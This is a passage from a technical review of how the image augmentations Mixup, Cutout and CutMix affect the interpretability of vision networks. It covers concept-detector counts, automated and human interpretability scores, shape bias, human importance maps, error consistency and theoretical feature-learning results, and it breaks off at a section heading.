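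A more favourable reading of the CutMix result is that some units that used to respond to a part or a material came to respond to the entire object. This could happen if CutMix makes a network use whole objects, as Yun and colleagues intended, and it would explain why the network gained object detectors and lost part and material detectors. But Cutout has the same purpose, and the network trained with it had fewer object detectors.

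SaliencyMix differs from CutMix mainly in where it cuts the patch, and the two networks' accuracies are only 0.14 points apart. It would be odd if that one change turned a gain in object detectors with CutMix into the lowest count of all with SaliencyMix. The difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs. The preprint can't rule this out because it presents only a bar chart of one network per method. Bau and colleagues included networks trained from different random starting points in their comparisons. The augmentation study needed the same check, and its later version omitted the concept test.

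### How selective a detector has to be

An overlap of 0.04 sounds low, and for rare concepts it is. In the wheel example, only 23% of the unit's most active area shows a wheel. The required share depends on how common the concept is. If a concept covers a fraction $c$ of all pixels, and a share $p$ of the unit's active area lies on it, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{0.01\,p}{0.01 + c - 0.01\,p} .$$

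Setting this to 0.04 gives the smallest share that makes the unit a detector.

| Pixels the concept covers | Share of the active area that must lie on it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 81% |
| More than 25% | Impossible |

In every possible case in the table, the unit must be at least four times as likely to be active on the concept as it would be by chance. This is evidence of a link, but it doesn't mean that the unit responds only to that concept. If a unit is a "detector" of something that covers 1% of the pixels, 92% of its active area can be on other things. A unit that responds perfectly to a very common background, such as sky in a collection of landscapes, can fail because the unit is active on only 1% of the pixels, which is too small an area to match the background.

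The choice of cut-off can also reverse a comparison. Imagine that network A has best overlaps of 0.041, 0.043 and 0.045 for three concepts, while network B has 0.038, 0.039 and 0.20 for the same concepts. A has three concepts above a cut-off of 0.04 and B has one, but raising the cut-off to 0.05 leaves A with none and B still with one. Won and colleagues report results only for 0.04, so it isn't clear how many of the lost concepts fell just below the cut-off.

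### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection can find only the concepts on its list. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) show what such a list can miss. They collected the image patches that activate each unit most and passed them to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. CLIP represents images and text as points in the same space, so a unit whose patches lie close to the phrase "curved horns" gets that label.

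Researchers examining how a ResNet-50 recognises oxen found that some of the important units matched none of their concept labels. They inspected the image patches by eye and found that one unit responded to palm trees and another to watermarks, both of which happen to appear with oxen in the training photographs. These units are easy to understand, and especially important to know about when checking the network for faults, but a concept test without labels for palm trees and watermarks would count them as uninterpretable.

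The labels may also be too broad. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, one of which was trained more extensively and was more accurate. The less trained model had a mop-like unit that responded to both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. The better-trained model had a unit specific to the Komondor. If the list of labels contains only "dog", the Komondor unit adds nothing to the concept count, and the count could even fall if the more general unit is lost. An augmentation that helped a network make finer distinctions might lower its count in the same way.

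### Counting concepts and counting units

Won and colleagues counted unique concepts, not the units that people can interpret. Suppose two layers have ten units each. In the first, six units respond to dogs and four to nothing recognisable, so the layer has six interpretable units but only one unique concept. In the second, one unit responds to dogs, one to wheels, one to the sky and seven to nothing recognisable, so the layer has three interpretable units and three unique concepts.

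The second layer covers more named concepts, but a unit picked at random from the first is twice as likely to be understandable. This difference matters in practice because Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred dog-related units in the better-trained ResNet-50, which would together count as one concept under the label "dog". The preprint's bars therefore don't show whether augmentation left the networks with fewer interpretable units or with more units that duplicate one another.

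### Testing units on people

Researchers can also test whether people can predict what a unit responds to, which doesn't require a list of concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

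The study covered 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. For every network, synthetic images designed to activate the unit helped people less than photographs did.

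The nine networks differed in size, design, training data and resistance to adversarial attacks, but the study did not compare augmentations. It does show that the training method can matter when the architecture stays the same. With synthetic examples, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks scored significantly higher than an ordinary one, though photographs worked better for both.

The 80% score came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images. The mildest change was to take them from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to guessing with synthetic images. People who understood a unit's strongest responses often couldn't predict its slightly weaker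 ones. Network Dissection bases its concept labels on the top 1% of activations, so they too may describe only a small part of what a unit does.

### An automated score for 835 networks

Human tests are too expensive to run on every unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of examples $E$. The probability of choosing correctly is

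$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big).$$

Here $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit more and $q^-$ the one that activates it less, while $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating examples. $\sigma$ turns the result into the probability of a correct choice, and $\alpha$ sets how far that probability is from 0.5. If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, the bracket is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. This is positive, so the probability is above 0.5. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average probability over 20 such choices.

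The score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to 0.82, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. In a harder test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to pick 42 units predicted to be easy and 42 predicted to be hard in each of two networks, none of which people had judged before. They then recruited 236 participants, who found the easy units easier than randomly chosen ones and the hard units harder.

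They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, GoogLeNet again scored highest, and most of the variation came from each network's least interpretable units. Network Dissection reveals little about those units, because it counts the concepts that at least one unit detects and ignores units that detect nothing.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. If a CutMix network scored below its baseline, the drop might therefore reflect this general trend rather than a specific effect of training on mixed images.

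The 835 networks almost certainly include some trained with Mixup and CutMix. Several of the ResNets are named after training recipes A1, A2 and A3, which are generally understood to combine both augmentations with many other changes. A ResNet-34 labelled A3 scored 0.904, just below GoogLeNet's 0.908. If it was trained with mixed images, then mixing images doesn't prevent a network from having highly interpretable units. But the study doesn't group networks by augmentation or compare each one with a baseline that differs only in augmentation, so it can't show whether the score would have been higher without mixing.

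### How layer and training time affect the result

Won and colleagues examined only the last convolutional layer. This could matter because the automated score, MIS, averaged over many networks, starts high in the early layers, dips, rises steadily through the middle and falls again in the last tenth of the network. An augmentation could reduce the number of concepts in the last layer and increase it in the layer before, and Won and colleagues would have measured only the reduction.

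The score also depends on how long a network is trained. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

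Dreyer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the layer just before the classifier, where the more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units. The two findings can both be right, because the MIS was an average over many layers and the last layers may become more specific to each class while earlier ones become harder to read. They also rely on different measures. Dreyer and colleagues define a unit's clarity as the average similarity between the images that activate it most. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ represent those images in the space of a model such as CLIP or DINOv2, then

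$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

A second score, polysemanticity, measures whether the unit responds to several unrelated things. The images are split into two groups, and the score is 1 minus the similarity between the groups.

One unit in their experiments responded to both feathers and sunsets. If five of its ten top images showed feathers and five showed sunsets, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between them, its clarity would be (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2)/45 = 0.47 and its polysemanticity would be 0.76. A unit with one vague theme, whose ten images all have a similarity of 0.47 to each other, would have the same clarity but a polysemanticity of only 0.19. In studies with more than 218 participants, the scores correlated with people's own judgements at above 0.74.

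Dreyer and colleagues used these scores to study dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained a VGG-13 network eight times for each setting and found that dropout made its units clearer but also more redundant. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 hardly changed. These results are relevant to Cutout, which Won and colleagues describe as a regional form of dropout, since it hides part of the picture instead of part of the network. A method of this kind can improve one aspect of interpretability and worsen another, and its effect in one architecture may not appear in another.

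### Concepts spread over several units

All these tests can miss a concept that the network stores across several units. For example, one unit's activation might be "wheel plus window" and another's "wheel minus window". Neither unit has a simple meaning, but adding the two activations gives a clean signal for wheels, and subtracting them gives one for windows. The next layer can easily do this arithmetic, so no information is lost. Researchers call such a combination of units a direction in activation space.

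There is still good reason to start with single units. *Network Dissection* tested whether random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units themselves, and a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concluded that single units are significantly more interpretable. But random combinations are a weak comparison, and a carefully chosen combination might be more interpretable than a single unit.

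A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for good combinations of units by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The benefit seems to depend on the layer. Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong improvement in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already had an average Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of 0.912. In a ResNet-50 layer that started at 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many units as the layer reached 0.922. If augmentation spreads concepts over more units, a ResNet-50 could therefore lose many of its concept detectors while the concepts remain easy to find as directions.

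Alternatively, the network may really hold fewer concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features small networks had learned on a set of artificial logic tasks. Dropout reduced the number by up to half, though it had less effect on larger networks. The proposed explanation is that each feature needs backup copies in other units, which leaves room for fewer features. Cutout might have a similar effect, but it hides pixels rather than switching off units, and the networks in the study had at most 128 hidden units, which makes them far smaller than ResNet-50.

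*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) combined autoencoders with human tests. In these tests, 377 people predicted where features from six vision transformers would be active in a new image and described what each feature represented. Foundation models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, were generally less interpretable than transformers of the same size trained on labelled images. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark. This doesn't contradict the negative correlation among the 835 networks, since a correlation of −0.5 would not be statistically significant with only six models.

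Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used sparse autoencoders or CLIP-based scores to isolate the effect of Cutout, Mixup or CutMix. *DUNE* (2026), for example, applies the clarity and polysemanticity scores to DINOv2, but it compares ways of separating a unit's different meanings after training. Dreyer and colleagues varied data augmentation, among other training choices, in networks trained for 100 epochs on a small subset of ImageNet. Their design, which included repeated training runs for dropout, would suit a direct test of the three augmentations on full-sized networks.

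## Do the models see more as people do?

Localization scores such as EnergyPG use the annotators' bounding box as the human answer, but the box gives a dog's face the same weight as the patch of carpet between its legs. Won and colleagues ran no tests with people, so we can't tell from their results whether networks trained with augmentation see an object more as a person does.

A network can behave like a person, giving the same answers and making the same mistakes. It can also rely on the same regions of a picture, or represent pictures similarly, so that two photographs that look alike to people produce similar activations in the network. One kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee another. For example, a person and a network may both recognise a duck, even though the person looks at its bill and the network relies on the water around it.

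Most of the human evidence on Mixup, Cutout and CutMix is about behaviour. The studies of image regions did not isolate the effects of these augmentations. Neither did the human tests of single units, which are the closest evidence on internal representation.

### What people see in a blended image

Mixup labels each blend by its mixing ratio, on the assumption that the blend's content matches that ratio. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) recruited 159 people for *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* to test whether blends look that way to people. In the main experiment, 81 of them judged 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 images. The participants knew which two classes each blend contained, and they estimated the mixing ratio and rated their confidence.

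People typically judged 50/50 blends correctly, but across the full range of ratios their answers followed an S-shaped curve instead of Mixup's straight line. A small change in the ratio shifted their answers more near the middle than near the ends. This fits earlier research on categorical perception, the tendency to sort a gradual change into distinct classes.

For some pictures, people's answers were much further from the formula. For one even blend of a bird and a cat, the average answer was 99% bird. People's confidence also fell from 0.79 for the most lopsided blends to 0.63 for even ones, and a Mixup label can't represent that kind of doubt.

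Another 70 participants picked the blend that looked most like an even mixture, and their average choice was again close to even. For 101 of the 249 image pairs, at least one version of the task gave a result 0.15 or more away from even, but only nine pairs did so in every version. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the researchers asked the question.

Collins and colleagues then trained two small networks on 7,000 ordinary images plus the 2,070 blends, and varied only the blends' labels. They compared the networks' predictions with the labels that about 50 people had given each of 3,000 test photographs. The table gives the cross-entropy between the predictions and these human labels, which is lower when a network's probabilities are closer to the spread of human answers.

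| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy with human answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends used | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 | 0.24 |
| Equal weight on every class | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| Mixup's formula | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| People's average ratio | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| People's ratio, softened by their uncertainty | 1.48 | 0.19 |

This is direct evidence that Mixup can bring a network's answers closer to people's, because the experiment varied the augmentation and used human answers as the standard. Blended images with random or equal labels made the match slightly worse, so the blends alone did not help. However, some of the gain may reflect better classification, because the networks had few ordinary images to learn from and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes.

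Mixup's labels don't match what people see, but replacing its ratios with people's own did not help until the labels also reflected people's uncertainty. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues used Mixup as usual, with new blends in every batch, but replaced the straight-line labels with curves fitted to people's answers. This did not make the networks more human-like. The cross-entropy was 1.16 with the fitted curves and 1.15 without.

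### Shape and texture

People mostly recognise objects by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet lean towards texture. Researchers measure this with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{correct shape answers}}{\text{correct shape answers} + \text{correct texture answers}} .$$

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured the effect of Cutout on shape bias, and *Robustmix* (Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of Mixup.

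| Augmentation | Network | Shape bias without it (%) | Shape bias with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, random crops | ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Cutout, centre crops | ResNet-50 | 25.2 | 20.3 |
| Mixup | ResNet-50 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Mixup | EfficientNet-B5 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

Cutout strengthens the network's preference for shape over texture with random crops but weakens it with centre crops. The increase with random crops comes mainly from fewer texture answers (45.2% of pictures instead of 48.4%), as shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.3%. Centre crops usually show most of the object's outline, and Cutout's blank squares may make that outline less reliable. Random crops already cut through many outlines, so the squares may do less additional harm.

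Mixup raised shape bias by 3 to 4 points in both networks, but other augmentations raised it far more. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, adding random noise to the training images increased ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Combining noise with blur, colour distortion, larger crops and longer training brought it to 62.2%, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Robustmix, Ngnawé and colleagues' variant of Mixup, reached 37.0% with ResNet-50. It blends the coarse detail of two pictures in one proportion and the fine detail in another, and usually gives the coarse detail more weight in the label. This rewards the network for using broad shapes. Ordinary Mixup doesn't, because it blends coarse and fine detail in the same proportion.

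Neither study reports a shape bias for CutMix. CutMix could plausibly push a network towards relying on texture, because its rectangles cut through outlines but leave patches of texture intact.

A higher shape bias doesn't make a network more human-like in every respect. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 augmentations, one at a time. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noisy or blurred pictures. Some of the augmentations hide part of the image, as Cutout does, but the paper's discussion gives no separate result for Cutout and doesn't mention Mixup or CutMix.

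*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found a similar conflict in adversarially trained networks. Stronger adversarial training increased shape bias but made the networks less robust to random distortions. The pictures used to measure shape bias are also artificial, so an augmentation could change the score by changing how a network handles their artefacts, much as blank squares can distort a deletion test.

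### The parts people find important

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a more detailed human standard than a box. The standard came from two online games in which one player picks out important parts of a photograph and a partner tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The partner is another person in the smaller game, Clicktionary, and a neural network in the larger one, ClickMe. Pixels count as important if players select them often. ClickMe has produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

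Players tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. They selected less of the background than the networks did. Judged by the players' choices, a heat map on a dog's face is much better than one on its tail, but both score the maximum of 1.0 on EnergyPG if they stay inside the dog's bounding box.

Fel and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. They used a rank correlation, scaled so that 100% means a network's maps match people's maps as closely as people's maps match one another. The best network reached only 38%. Half the networks did no better than a single map made by averaging all the human maps, which highlights the centre and is the same for every picture.

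Newer and more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%. It was trained with both Mixup and CutMix, but it also differs from older networks in its architecture and much of the rest of its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the augmentations.

Another experiment in the study shows that a network trained with Mixup can agree closely with people. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with Mixup, label smoothing and an extra objective that rewarded gradient maps for matching the human ones. One of them, a vision transformer, reached 72.6% agreement, compared with 28.7% for the ordinary version, and was also more accurate. The experiment had no matching networks without Mixup, so it can't show whether Mixup raised or lowered agreement.

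The result also depended on the kind of map. Fel and colleagues found that the extra objective made the transformer's gradient maps much more human-like but hardly changed its attention maps, whose correlation with human maps was 0.38 with the objective and 0.39 without it.

The human maps may also help explain why SaliencyMix localizes objects poorly. The method assumes that the most eye-catching part of a picture shows the object. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which reports on Clicktionary, found that the parts people need for recognition were at best weakly related to maps of what is eye-catching. A SaliencyMix patch cut from a picture of a dog could therefore miss the dog's face and still give the dog its full share of the label.

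Even when a network and a person rely on the same region, they may use it differently. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. They gave the networks the same task. Networks whose maps agreed better with ClickMe also tended to respond more like people as pixels were revealed, but the correlation was only 0.51. With Clicktionary maps, it was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

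Tests like this may favour people because people chose the visible parts. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a similar problem in research on the smallest crop of a picture that people can still recognise. When people's performance determined the crops, trimming them slightly further lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but the algorithms' recognition by only 14. When a machine determined the crops, recognition fell by a fairly large amount for the network but only a small amount for people.

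### Making the same mistakes

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures whether a network and a person tend to be right and wrong on the same ones:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m) .$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that the person and the network both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given the person's accuracy $p_h$ and the network's accuracy $p_m$. If both are right 80% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76, the consistency is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25.

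*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but that their consistency with people was barely above chance. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but still made different mistakes from people. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images, instead of about one million, were often more consistent with people.

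The study grouped networks by architecture, training objective and amount of data, and did not compare networks trained with and without Mixup, Cutout or CutMix. Two of its smaller experiments are still relevant. The first examined SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images and copes unusually well with some distortions. Ordinary supervised networks did just as well when Geirhos and colleagues trained them with SimCLR's augmentations (crops, colour changes and blur). Augmentation can clearly change how a network behaves on altered pictures, but this experiment measured accuracy rather than shared mistakes.

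In the other experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested soft labels. They relabeled ImageNet using CLIP, whose mistakes were the most human-like in the study, and trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top choice for each picture and another on its full set of probabilities. Neither was much closer to people on any measure, so soft labels don't automatically make a network's mistakes more human-like, although Mixup uses a different kind of soft label.

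### Partly hidden objects

People can often recognise an animal when most of it is behind a fence or another animal. If Cutout and CutMix teach networks to use whatever part of an object remains visible, they should help networks do this too. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues tested Mixup and CutMix, but not Cutout, on objects from video frames in 23 classes. They fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet on unobstructed objects, with or without one of the augmentations.

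Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst compared with others who labelled the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two of the networks, the convolutional ResNeXt-50 and the transformer Swin-B.

| Classifier | Augmentation in fine-tuning | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
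|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | Neither | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Mixup | 77.2 | 65.8 | 57.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 63.6 | 58.2 |
| Swin-B | Neither | 91.8 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Swin-B | Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Swin-B | CutMix | 92.9 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| People | – | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

Mixup and CutMix both moved ResNeXt-50 further from human accuracy, while Mixup moved Swin-B slightly closer. But these differences are small. Each level had only 184 pictures, so Mixup's loss of 4.4 points on the most hidden objects amounts to eight pictures. On the full test set of about 26,400 pictures, ResNeXt-50 scored 49.6% on those objects without either augmentation, 49.0% with Mixup and 48.0% with CutMix. For Swin-B, the figures were 59.4%, 59.7% and 58.1%.

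CutMix helped ResNeXt-50 with some kinds of artificial covering. When zebra-striped boxes hid more than half of the object, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 35.7% with Mixup and to 48.4% with CutMix. With plain white boxes, CutMix lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 52.7%.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that networks rank in much the same order whether the covering is artificial or a real object. That seems reasonable for large differences between architectures. But for Mixup and CutMix in ResNeXt-50, a test with striped boxes would show a large benefit that disappears when real objects block the view.

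The study may understate what the augmentations can do, because it applied them only during fine-tuning. A network trained on ImageNet with CutMix throughout might behave differently. The Swin-B comparison is also hard to interpret, because Swin-B's standard ImageNet training already includes Mixup and CutMix.

### Whether the maps help anyone

A heat map could differ from what people look at and still help them understand a network. Researchers can test this by asking people to rate the maps or to do a task with them. In a March 2026 study, Bhusal and Alam asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks for each picture. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it contained enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

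| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Training can therefore clearly change how people judge a network's maps. But this training didn't mix images or labels, so the result doesn't apply to Mixup or CutMix.

The trust ratings also need careful interpretation. On the two datasets in the human study, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on normal pictures as the ordinary ones. Participants judged individual maps without knowing which network had produced them, so they may have been responding mostly to how clean the maps looked. Many described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy.

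Task-based studies are a stricter test because participants' answers can be wrong. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's answers, using either heat maps or other information. Heat maps were no more useful than similar pictures from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who used heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

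HIVE, which Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of such tasks for comparing kinds of explanation. Its first studies had nearly 1,000 participants and covered GradCAM and three other methods. Explanations made participants more inclined to believe a prediction, even when it was wrong, and participants could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A training method that makes maps more convincing could therefore make this problem worse.

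Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well people did when they used the maps. These scores included a localization measure and deletion tests, the same general kinds of measure that Won and colleagues use. A network's EnergyPG, which is lower with CutMix, is thus weak evidence of how useful its maps would be to a doctor checking a scan.

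## What theory says about the features learned

A network can learn to recognise dogs by their faces alone, or by their faces, tails and paws. If an augmentation makes it use more of the dog, its heat maps should change. Several research groups have tried to prove which features a network learns under each augmentation. Real photographs and deep networks are too complicated for such proofs, so the researchers use artificial images and very small networks.

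### Images made of patches

In these models, an image is a set of patches, and each patch is a vector, or list of numbers. A feature is a fixed vector that indicates the class, as a dog's face indicates a dog. Common features appear in most images of their class, and rare features in only a few. Other patches contain random noise that differs in every image and is unrelated to the class. Some models also add a faint copy of a feature from either class, which can mislead the network.

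The network has one layer of trainable neurons. Each neuron compares its weights $w$ with a patch $x$ by taking their inner product, $\langle w, x\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then applies an activation function $\phi$ and adds up the results for all $P$ patches. With two classes and one neuron for each, the output is

$$f(X) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi\big(\langle w_1, x_p\rangle\big) - \sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi\big(\langle w_{-1}, x_p\rangle\big),$$

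and a positive value means the first class.

The network can fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, but only the feature helps with new images. The outcome depends on how fast the network learns each during gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. Early in training, the response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of images that contain it. A noise patch appears in only one image, so the response to it depends on its strength, measured by its squared length.

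Suppose there are 100 dog pictures, of which 90 show a face and 10 show only a tail. Every picture also has its own noise patch with a squared length of 30. The response to the face then grows by 90 units per step, the response to each noise patch by 30 and the response to the tail by 10. If a picture stops influencing training once its score reaches 8, a face picture gets 6 points from the face and 2 from its noise, while a tail picture gets 2 from the tail and 6 from its noise. A new tail picture has different noise, so it gets only the 2 points from the tail. In the theorems, the growth rates differ so much that the tail's share of the score is practically zero.

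### Cutout and CutMix

In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) compared training with Cutout, with CutMix and with no augmentation. Each of their images has one feature patch, one patch of strong noise and at least six patches of weak noise. The feature can be common, rare or extremely rare. They assume that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise and extremely rare features.

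The theorems show that plain training learns only the common features. It classifies every training image correctly, but does no better than guessing on new images with rarer features. Cutout also learns the rare features but not the extremely rare ones, and CutMix learns all three kinds. If 80% of images have a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one, accuracy on new images is about 90% for plain training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix.

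Cutout helps because it sometimes blanks out the strong noise. In the dog example, when Cutout removes the noise patch from a tail picture, the network learns to recognise the picture by its tail if the remaining weak noise grows by only 4 units per step, since the tail grows by 10. But the network still doesn't learn a feature that appears in just one picture, because that feature grows by only 1 unit per step and the weak noise covers too many patches for Cutout to remove.

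CutMix works differently because its label depends only on how many patches come from each image. If most of the evidence for "dog" is in one patch, the network's output changes sharply depending on whether that patch was pasted over, even when the label is the same. Because the loss function is convex, this variation always raises the loss. Oh and Yun prove that the loss is lowest when every patch in a training image contributes equally to the output. The network therefore learns even the rarest features, but it also memorises the noise, which they acknowledge could hurt performance on real images.

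### Mixup

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses similar images, each with one common or one rare feature. If a fraction $\rho$ of images have a rare feature, a classifier trained without Mixup misclassifies at least $\rho/2.01$ of new images, which is about half of those with a rare feature. With Mixup, the error rate is close to zero at some point during training.

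The proof relies on blends that put a common and a rare feature in the same patch. Zou and colleagues use the activation function $\phi(z)=z^2$, so a patch pushes a neuron's weights in the direction $2\langle w,x\rangle x$. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 on the face and 0 on the tail. A picture with only a tail gives an inner product of 0 and doesn't change the neuron. But for a blend of 0.7 face and 0.3 tail, the inner product is 2.1 and the push is

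$$2 \times 2.1 \times (0.7\,\text{face} + 0.3\,\text{tail}) = 2.94\,\text{face} + 1.26\,\text{tail}.$$

The neuron's response to the face has helped it learn the tail. A dog's tail can also be blended with a cat's face, but Zou and colleagues show that the push towards the correct class is stronger.

Most of this benefit comes early in training. In a simulation with 300 images, the network kept its response to the rare feature after Mixup was switched off halfway through training, and its response to the common feature increased. Similarly, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without crops or flips was more accurate if Mixup stopped after 125 of 200 epochs. These networks finish training on ordinary images with one-hot labels, and their training loss soon falls close to zero. Their heat maps could therefore help separate the effect of features learned with Mixup from the effect of low confidence.

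In both models, each image has only one feature of its class, so learning more features helps classify more images but doesn't necessarily widen the heat map for any one of them. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, put two features of the class in every image. In the simplest version, the features have strengths $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, with $\beta$ varying between 0.1 and 0.9. Midpoint Mixup always blends two images equally and gives each class half of the label.

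Suppose a network recognises dogs and cats only by their faces, with a weight of 10 on each. Midpoint Mixup blends a dog picture with a face strength of 0.9 and a cat picture with a face strength of 0.1, and labels the result 50% dog. The dog score is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 4.5$ and the cat score is 0.5, so the network gives "dog" a probability of 98%. If the network also gives tails a weight of 10, and the tail strengths are 0.1 for the dog and 0.9 for the cat, both scores are 5 and the probability matches the label. Midpoint Mixup therefore rewards the network for using both features equally. Plain training doesn't, because the face alone is enough to classify every picture.

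Chidambaram and colleagues analyze a two-layer network on data where each class has two features. They prove that plain training learns exactly one feature for almost every class, while midpoint Mixup learns both for every class. They count a feature as learned if the network still classifies correctly when the other feature is blanked out, so their definition is a kind of deletion test. Small differences in the starting weights determine which feature plain training learns.

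Their assumptions are far from realistic. The length of each patch must grow at least as fast as the twentieth power of the number of classes, although they stress that much weaker conditions would probably do. They also tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, each with a picture from another class attached as extra colour channels. The two pictures were scaled so that one was fainter when the other was stronger. When the network was tested with the extra channels blank, the error rate averaged over five runs was 27.8% with plain training, 22.3% with midpoint Mixup and 18.5% with ordinary Mixup. The Mixup networks had evidently learned more from the original pictures.

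### Theories that disagree about Mixup

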